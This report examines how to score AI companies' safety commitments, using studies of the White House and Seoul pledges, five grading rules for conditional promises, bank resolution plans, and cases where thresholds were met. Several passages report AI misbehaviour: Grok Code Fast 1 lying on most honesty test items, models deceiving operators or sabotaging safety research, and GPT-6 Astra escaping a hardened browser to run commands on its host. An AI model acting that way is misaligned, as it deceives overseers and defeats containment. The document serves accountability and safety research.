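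The theory also poses a problem for grading conduct. Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the familiar gap between policy and practice hides a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the policy does little for the goal. They add that monitoring such work makes organisations more complex and often diverts resources from their main purpose.

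Suppose Corvane starts giving its outside testers the full month before every release. If the testers only ask the model textbook biology questions, and the real danger is that it can talk a novice through a failed experiment, Corvane will have followed its policy perfectly but learned little about the danger. A grader would notice this only by judging the tests themselves.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

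Economists also judge how far to believe a promise by what the speaker gives up to make it. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the speaker. A careless company can make such a statement as easily as a careful one, so the audience learns little from it unless the company has no reason to mislead them. A costly signal is more informative because a company that doesn't mean it would be reluctant to make the sacrifice.

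*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this distinction to AI policy. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. One kind is "tying hands", where the harm comes from breaking a public commitment, such as a promise to test models. Another is "sunk costs", which the sender accepts from the start. By this definition, a written policy can be a costly signal only if somebody would notice a breach and penalise the company for it.

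AI companies' commitments differ a lot by this standard:

| Commitment | Cost of making it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| To support a pause if major rivals also pause | Almost none | None until the rivals agree |
| To "consider" pausing | Almost none | None, since almost any decision would satisfy it |
| To follow a detailed safety framework | Staff time | Bad publicity, and in California a possible fine of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
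| To allow a month of outside testing before each release | Little at first, then fees and delay at every launch | Bad publicity, if outsiders learn the dates |
| To let former employees criticise the company | Possible criticism as soon as people leave | Bad publicity and perhaps a legal dispute |
| To refuse a customer's terms | The lost contract | Bad publicity, if the company later accepts similar terms |

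The first row describes recent events. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, and none promised to go first. They may be sincere, and there are sensible reasons not to stop alone, but a company with no wish to pause could have said the same.

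Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates the last row. The company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company that didn't care about those limits would have had little reason to give up the money.

Losing the contract over its refusal was good evidence that Anthropic meant the two limits it had set, but not that those limits were enough or that Anthropic could tell how a customer was using its model. The Future of Life Institute also recounts an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

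## How often have companies kept the promises that have already come due?

A company can go years without meeting the trigger for an if-then commitment, but some of AI companies' promises have no trigger. The White House signatories agreed to start work immediately, and the Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Outsiders have checked both sets of promises and found that companies have visibly kept roughly half of each, though the exact share depends heavily on what the checker counts as keeping a promise.

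### From eight commitments to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, the commitment on harms to society became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores.

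A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers read blog posts, research papers, model cards and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

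Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blame many of the disagreements on the wording of the commitments, which never specifies how much testing or privacy protection is enough.

Anthropic's score for protecting its model weights shows how this works. The commitment has three indicators:

- **Secure storage.** Anthropic described security measures aimed specifically at its weights, such as controls that require two people to act together, so it got the point.
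- **Insider threats.** Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a programme to deal with risks from its own staff, so it got this point too.
- **Limited access.** The policy mentioned tools for managing access but didn't say that only people who needed the weights for their jobs could reach them. Anthropic got no point.

Anthropic scored two out of three (67%) on this commitment, and no developer of frontier models scored higher. But the evidence was Anthropic's own account of its security, much of it in its safety framework. A study of whether companies keep their promises therefore gave credit for statements in another written policy, without requiring anyone outside Anthropic to confirm them.

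### What the companies scored

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract on the conference website, but as 53.3% and 54% in different places in the paper. The 16 company scores listed in the paper average 52.5%.

The averages for the individual commitments vary much more:

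| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models before release | 3 | 35% |
| Help with large social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Make it easy to report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Protect unreleased weights | 3 | 17% |

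The paper gives a second average for weight security, 22.9%. The difference seems to come from the score given to Palantir, a data-analysis company that doesn't build frontier models. Giving Palantir a zero produces the lower average, and giving it full credit by default produces the higher one. Weight security has the lowest average either way.

The high score for labelling AI-generated content comes partly from the same kind of default. Companies whose flagship models don't produce audio or images got all four points automatically. Inflection, for example, scored 37% overall, but would have scored 27% without those four indicators. The eight companies whose flagship models do produce audio or images still averaged 84% on this commitment, so most of them had taken real action.

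Some of the other points were also easy to get. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. All 16 also got a point for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose testing covered every area of risk named in the commitment.

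### Why the early signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. Apple, the last to sign, had only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the difference between the two larger groups, since both had at least 15 months. They suggest that the commitments better matched how the first group already did business.

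Signing early seems to matter less than being a large developer with its own frontier models. Six of the seven early signatories were also members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, and those six had the highest scores in the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average for the companies that signed in September.

Forum membership also raised scores directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence on two of the information-sharing indicators. Members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The two indicators account for only about 5 points of that gap, so most of it must have other causes.

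One cause may be that the White House asked very different companies for nearly the same commitments. A promise to guard unreleased model weights is barely relevant to a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's role, or at least its part of the industry.

### What a score of zero means

A company would get no credit for safety measures it didn't publish. If Corvane, the invented company, had excellent security but kept the details confidential, it would score zero, the same as a competitor that left its weights on an open server. IBM sells security services to other businesses, including insider-threat detection. It may well use those services when it trains its own models, but it got 0% for protecting its weights because it didn't clearly say so.

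Wang and colleagues still think scoring disclosures is appropriate, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies have said they support transparency. They also think it makes the comparison fairer, since each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. Some secrecy about weight security is justified, but at least one company met each of the three indicators in that area, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

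That is a good answer if the purpose is to hold companies to account, but it doesn't tell us whose weights are safe.

The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when something else the company was doing worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could lose a point for lack of evidence but not for a breach.

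The average of 52% doesn't mean companies kept 52% of their promises. The true figure could be higher, because companies do things they don't publish, or lower, because they may describe their work too favourably. The study also has no measurements from before July 2023, so it can't show how much of this work the companies did because of the commitments.

A grader could try to fill the gaps by asking the companies. According to Wang and colleagues, *MIT Technology Review* did this on the first anniversary of the commitments, and six of the original seven signatories replied. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting, which largely agrees with Wang and colleagues' own results. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, also wrote to Amazon in December 2024 asking for a statement on its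 progress. Replies can reveal unpublished work, but the grader then has to rely on the company's word.

Wang and colleagues suggest instead that each signatory publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it did about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company did enough.

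### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework should be easier to score, since the framework is a public document and was due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

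The group's figure of ten failures includes companies that did publish something. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, appears to show which companies had one soon after the deadline. Nine of the sixteen did: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published only a draft.

By December 2025, xAI had replaced its draft with a full framework, bringing the total to ten. METR still listed Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, as having no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. These six companies are probably the ones that got an F from the Midas Project.

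Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit: Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax, according to a comparison of the original signatories with METR's list. The UK government added new signatories to its own list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so it is debatable whether a late signatory should count as having missed it. Magic already had a framework and Nvidia published one later in 2025, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not published one by December.

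Publishing a framework was only part of the promise, which also covered risk thresholds and what to do if a model exceeded them. METR has recorded which frameworks contain these elements, so we can apply stricter and looser standards to the same sixteen companies:

| Standard | Original signatories that met it |
|---|---|
| Published any account of AI safety practices | 12 of 16 |
| Published a safety framework | 10 of 16 |
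| Set capability thresholds in the framework | 8 of 16 |
| Also set conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 of 16 |
| Fulfilled every part of the promise, according to the Midas Project | 6 of 16 |

The last row describes February 2025, and the others use METR's records from December. Between 38% and 75% of companies kept this promise, depending on the standard. The last two rows have the same total but not the same set of companies. Meta's framework has thresholds and conditions for halting, so it passes based on METR's records, but the Midas Project failed it.

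There was reason to be strict with Meta, because its framework promised to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A company relying on either clause could drop a costly safeguard without breaking its framework. It is reasonable to count such a document as published on time, but harder to count it as the commitment that the two governments announced in Seoul.

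### Missing a deadline and never having one

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists four companies without a framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Of these, only Mistral and Z.ai broke a promise they had signed in Seoul in May 2024, when Z.ai was called Zhipu. Both were almost 16 months late when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

METR doesn't list Alibaba or DeepSeek as signatories, so the Seoul deadline didn't apply to them. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made similar commitments in China, which a grader could check separately. Mistral and Z.ai should score worse than Alibaba and DeepSeek on adherence, but all four have the same gap in documenting their plans for severe risks.

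The two companies benefited from signing, which is a reason to penalise them, though some people will find this perverse because they were at least willing to sign. In May 2024 they appeared alongside OpenAI and Google in a government announcement about responsible AI. Jimmy Pham, the Midas Project's programme manager, warned about companies that profit from the reputation a promise brings without keeping it.

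### Why the rankings differ from the institute's

The studies agree about which companies are near the top. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three highest scores in the White House study and the Future of Life Institute's index, and Anthropic also leads the Midas Project's list. Cumming described a widening gap between these three and the other companies in the previous edition of the institute's index, and blamed it partly on how little the others disclose. All three assessments depend partly on disclosure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

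Only four companies appear in both the White House study and the institute's latest index, and they rank in almost the same order. OpenAI ranks above Anthropic in the first and below it in the second, while Google is third of the four and Meta fourth in both. In the White House study, OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator out of 30. That lead depended on the commitment to help with large social problems, where OpenAI got two points, for working on cancer care and training teachers, and Anthropic got none. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead by 89% to 85%.

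The two scorecards also use different evidence. The institute's experts looked at a later period and could consider conduct, so OpenAI's disputes with former staff, which had no effect on its 83% score on the other scorecard, could lower its grade in the index.

The institute also gives little weight to the Seoul promise. Its Seoul indicator is worth one sixtieth of the overall score on the equal-weight baseline. Z.ai, which still has no framework, ranked two places above xAI, which published its framework late.

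## How can a promise be scored before its condition has been met?

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was fairly easy to score because it had a deadline, but most promises inside the frameworks have none. A company says what it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough, and a grader has to decide how much credit the promise deserves before that happens.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

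METR introduced the idea in 2023, calling it a responsible scaling policy. The Transformer newsletter article *What would evidence-based AI policy* also credits researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer.

The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that people can adopt conditional commitments without agreeing on whether the major risks are imminent. This probably helped the idea spread, but it also makes the promises hard to score. An executive who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are unrealistic can sign a strict promise about them and expect never to have to act on it.

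*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), breaks such a commitment into two measurable parts. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign that the safeguards work, such as how often attackers get past them. Each has a threshold, and a model that reaches the risk threshold must have safeguards that reach the control threshold.

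In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The accepted risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Companies have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice they can mainly vary the capability of the models they build. If their safeguards can't reach the control threshold, they must pause development. Campos and colleagues also want a named senior manager to be responsible for each risk, and clear rules for deciding whether to go ahead. They concede that it is still difficult to calculate the level of risk that corresponds to a test score.

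Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had most of these parts. According to METR, one of its thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because safety training could hide this ability, Anthropic would test for it in versions of the model without that training. A model over the threshold needed safeguards that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to beat consistently, and stronger security for its weights. If Anthropic couldn't provide these or an adequate stopgap, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. Without the required security, it would also pause training of any equally capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a stopgap.

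The word "significantly" still leaves a lot to judgement. xAI's framework instead sets a numerical threshold, under which the company will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is easier to check, at least for anyone who has xAI's internal test, but it measures how often the model refuses, not how much the model could help someone who got around the refusals.

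Companies generally describe their triggers better than their responses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scoring sheet based on SaferAI's criteria, gives five companies an average of 44% for their risk indicators and 29% for their control indicators.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose a scorecard has ten items of equal weight. Nine cover things that Corvane, the invented company, should already have done, and it has earned five points on them. The tenth is its promise to stop training any model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, unless its safeguards pass a set test. No Corvane model has come close to that threshold. The grader could use any of five rules:

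| Rule | Credit for the promise | Corvane's total |
|---|---|---|
| Give full credit for the text | 1 | 60% |
| Give no credit until the condition is met | 0 | 50% |
| Leave the item out as not applicable | None, and nine items count | 56% |
| Give credit for readiness | 0.4 | 54% |
| Discount the credit by the chance that Corvane keeps the promise | 0.32 | 53% |

The readiness figure assumes that Corvane has made two of five necessary preparations. The discounted figure comes from a formula explained below.

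Giving full credit for a promise's text rewards companies for committing early and in detail, but companies can game it by making strict promises about distant events. SaferAI comes closest to this rule, although it deducts marks for phrases like "may consider", and its highest score for a policy on halting development was 50%. Stelling and colleagues gave that score to four companies, including OpenAI, which had committed to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, and xAI, which had said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul promises also graded the text of conditions for halting, because companies only had to write those conditions by the deadline.

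A grader who gives no credit for a promise until its condition is met rewards only what a company has done. This stops companies from earning points for empty promises, but it also removes a reason to write promises down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close. But a grader cannot mark a company down for breaking that promise if the company never made it.

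Companies can also game this rule, because they usually decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. A company that expects to respond badly once the condition is met can set the threshold very high or test for it half-heartedly. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is the existing scorecard closest to this rule, but it ignores companies' documents altogether, so a promise would earn no credit there even after its condition had been met.

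Leaving the item out means Corvane neither gains nor loses from a situation it hasn't faced, but a competitor that never made the promise could have the same item left out and get the same score. Companies would also have a reason to argue that awkward conditions don't apply to them. The study of the White House commitments used a similar but more generous method and gave full marks for items that didn't apply.

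Graders can give a company credit for readiness, meaning the work it does before it needs the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's index does this in places, by grading the tests that companies have run on their current models and the controls they use to detect misbehaviour by models inside the company. In the index's framework domain, the experts mainly grade the text of the policies, but they also discuss whether the promises will last, which is an informal version of the discounting rule. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got a B-, the highest grade in that domain, so any discount was probably modest.

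### What counts as being ready

For Corvane's promise, a grader could look for five preparations: a test that can detect the dangerous ability, a working safeguard, an attempt by outsiders to defeat that safeguard, a named person with the authority to stop training, and a rehearsal of the decision. Corvane has two of the five, the test and the named person, so its score is 0.4.

Graders can reasonably expect companies to do this work early. Campos and colleagues argue that a company can do most of it before the final training run, including working out how harm could happen, setting thresholds and predicting which safeguards it will need. It then only has to measure the model and look for dangers it missed. Starting early also reduces the pressure to cut corners before a release date.

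A company's readiness to keep a promise is harder to assess than the wording of its policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of information reviewers could use to check whether a company follows its framework, and all four would help to assess readiness. An organisation chart shows who is supposed to make a decision. Internal reports show how the company puts its policy into practice, and staff interviews show whether people follow the procedures. Monitoring systems and code show whether a safeguard exists and is switched on. Public scorecards rarely use any of this information beyond the organisation chart.

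SaferAI gave Nvidia 75% for its escalation procedures, the highest score of the twelve companies, largely because Nvidia's framework commits to "regular safety drills". Stelling and colleagues scored only the framework, so Nvidia could get this score without having held a drill. A readiness grader would ask when the last drill took place, who took part, what went wrong and what Nvidia changed afterwards.

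A grader also learns little from the name of the person who can stop a launch if that person is responsible for revenue. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Companies could game a readiness score by rehearsing easy scenarios or building safeguards that no serious attacker has tried to beat, so it matters how the grader checks. Homewood and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a company has implemented each control and checking whether each process meets a target level of maturity. A drill in which everyone made the wrong decision could pass the first check but should fail the second.

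Readiness is also better evidence for some promises than for others. Strong security takes a long time to build, so a company that has built it has shown some commitment. Stopping a training run takes almost no time and depends mostly on the company's willingness to accept the losses. The company can prepare to some extent, for example by signing contracts that allow it to delay a launch, but a grader would learn little from a drill about whether the executives would stop a real run.

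### Discounting a promise

The fifth rule tries to put a number on that uncertainty. Let *r* be the chance that the company acts as promised if the condition is met while the present text is in force. Let *d* be the chance that the company weakens the text first. Then:

credit = *r* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose Corvane's promise to stop training is firm enough that the company would probably honour it if the condition were met, but so costly that the company will probably rewrite it first. With *r* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.6, the promise scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A competitor promises only to delay release, and leaves its executives some discretion. It is less likely to act, but it also has less reason to change the wording. With *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, its promise scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

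A grader who gave full credit for the text would presumably rank Corvane's promise higher. The discount reverses that ranking, but the reversal depends on some debatable assumptions.

*d* depends partly on how long the promise has to last. If Corvane has a 20% chance of weakening the promise in any given year and the condition is four years away, *d* is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 0.59. If the condition is one year away, *d* is 0.2 and the promise scores 0.64, which is more than the competitor's promise could score even if it were certain never to change. The same text can therefore deserve a higher score as the condition gets closer.

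The formula also gives no credit once a company has weakened its promise, although the company might still do what it originally said. If the chance of that is *x* for both companies, Corvane's promise is worth 0.32 + 0.6*x* and its competitor's is worth 0.45 + 0.1*x*. Corvane's is worth more if *x* is above 0.26.

The formula still leaves out how much good the promised action would do. A promise to hold a meeting about a dangerous model could score close to 1, since the company would probably keep it and never need to change it. A company could therefore game this rule most easily by promising very little. A grader could multiply the credit by the value of the action, but would have to estimate that value too. With this change, the competitor would keep its lead only if delaying release was worth at least 71% as much as stopping training.

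### Why the estimates are weak

A grader estimating *r* might start with the company's record on promises that have come due. But many of those were promises to publish something or to describe existing work, and a company that published its framework on time might still refuse to stop an expensive training run.

The wording also gives some clues. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy that said the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Whether Anthropic would apply its full safeguards therefore depended partly on other companies, so a grader would have had to predict their behaviour too.

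Expert judgement could fill some of the gaps. Campos and colleagues suggest linking test scores to real-world risk through Delphi surveys, in which experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Graders could use the same method to estimate *r*. The experts might converge on a number, but too few conditions have been met to judge how accurate such estimates tend to be.

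There is more evidence on *d* because old versions of the frameworks are public. In December 2025, METR listed eight companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute says four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its index doesn't cover the other four (G42, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia), so the share of the eight that have weakened or voided their pledges is between 50% and 100%.

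Even if all four companies weakened their pledges, that would be weak evidence of a high overall rate. If the true rate were 47%, all four would still do so about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes the companies act independently, but one company's retreat makes it easier for the next to follow.

Graders would also disagree about what counts as weakening. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. If he is right, companies should publish imperfect frameworks and correct them. A grader who counted every correction against them would encourage companies to keep bad rules or to write vague ones that never need changing. A company's reasons for a change help to distinguish a correction from a retreat, but they aren't conclusive. Anthropic no longer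 has its unilateral pause commitments, though Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining at length why it removed them.

I would therefore not trust a published score that depended on the difference between *d* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.6. The formula is more useful for making graders state their assumptions.

### How US regulators judge plans for bank failures

Bank regulators also have to grade plans for events that haven't happened, and they do it mainly by examining readiness. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how each bank could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the rest of the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans.

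The regulators assume that a bank has failed and ask whether its plan would work, so they don't need to estimate the chance of failure. They check whether each important subsidiary would have enough capital and cash, whether the directors would get a warning in time to file for bankruptcy, and whether shared staff and computer systems would keep running while the bank was broken up.

In April 2016, the two agencies announced their decisions on the plans of eight large US banks. They jointly found five of the plans not credible, or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy: those of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone reached that conclusion about Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone about Morgan Stanley's. Neither agency reached it about Citigroup's plan, though that plan had shortcomings too.

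"Not credible" meant that the plan had specific deficiencies that could prevent it from working, not that the bank was about to fail or that its executives were lying. JPMorgan Chase, for example, lacked adequate methods for estimating how much cash its main subsidiaries would need during a failure and for keeping that cash available to them.

The five banks had until 1 October to correct the deficiencies. If they didn't, the agencies could impose stricter capital and liquidity requirements or restrict their growth and activities. Four banks succeeded. In December, the agencies found that Wells Fargo had corrected only one of its three deficiencies, and they barred it from setting up international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank revised its plan again.

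The non-profit groups that produce AI scorecards could copy parts of this. They could list the deficiencies that would stop a safeguard or a halt from working, give the company a date to fix them, and publish a second verdict after that date. This would be more useful to the company than a letter grade, and harder to satisfy just by improving the wording. But the bank regulators could demand confidential information and punish a bank that didn't improve, and the non-profits can do neither. Even with those powers, the two agencies disagreed about two of the eight plans.

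A workable plan may also go unused. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over instead of carrying out the resolution plan they had prepared.

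## What did companies do when the conditions were met or came close?

Since May 2025, at least four AI companies have each released a model that met a condition in the company's own written safety framework, or came close enough that the company or its critics said it did.

A grader can record a promise as kept or broken when its wording and the company's actions are both clear. If the company changed the promise before it could apply, "rewritten" is a more accurate label. Other cases remain unclear because the wording supports two readings or outsiders can't see what the company did.

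| Case | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could significantly help novices make weapons of mass destruction | Kept, but partly rewritten first |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" in biology | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Lies more than half the time on a test | Broken |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | "High" in cybersecurity | Unclear, probably broken |
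| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Material increase in performance | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Safeguards kept, by OpenAI's account; promise to halt unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | "High" in AI self-improvement | Kept, by OpenAI's account |

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that crossed the weapons threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it had not concluded that it had. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored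 about 2.5 times as high as the plans of people who had only the internet.

About a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Such employees are very hard to stop, so this may have been a sensible correction. But the change also made the requirement easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, and a grader should record that along with the fact that Anthropic activated ASL-3 promptly.

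OpenAI was similarly cautious in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security for models with that rating, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use them. OpenAI launched the model with safeguards for that level. It later noted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had outlined its preparations in June 2025.

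Both companies deserve some credit for acting before they had proof, since the tests are too indirect to provide it. But when a company acts early, it can be unclear which obligations it has accepted, as happened with OpenAI's next High rating.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards.

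The framework requires OpenAI to secure a model at that level, guard against misuse when releasing it to outsiders, and guard against misalignment when deploying it internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means that the model pursues harmful actions without being told to, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research.

The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. On its reading, the launch breached both OpenAI's framework and the California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this reading was wrong, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reports that OpenAI had tried to clarify the matter in the system card, where it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the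 ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

That phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI could argue that the risk explains the purpose of the safeguard, so a model without the risk doesn't need it. That reading is possible, but not the most natural.

The framework also lets OpenAI make this argument properly, since one claim it may use to satisfy the misalignment requirement is that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. But OpenAI would have to support that claim with evidence, and Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company has acknowledged it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, so her account isn't neutral. She adds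 that two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, didn't find the wording ambiguous either.

The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The misalignment requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment, so releasing the model to customers wouldn't by itself trigger it. OpenAI's own engineers probably used its best coding model widely, but a grader would want evidence of that before recording a clear breach.

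A company may reasonably clarify an ambiguous rule, but a clarification published with a launch should apply only to later launches. Otherwise, the company could decide what its promise meant after learning what keeping it would require.

### Google and xAI

Google's framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

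When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later said Google had carried out additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. The additional evaluations may still have been enough to keep the promise, but outsiders can't check because Google didn't show them.

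In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

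Unless the framework exempted coding models, xAI broke its promise. Consistent with this, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI generally that links a breached threshold to release decisions. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but presumably means the rate of lying.

### Astra and the promise to halt

For cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two levels, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

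Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of them in training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one case in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that were previously unknown. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

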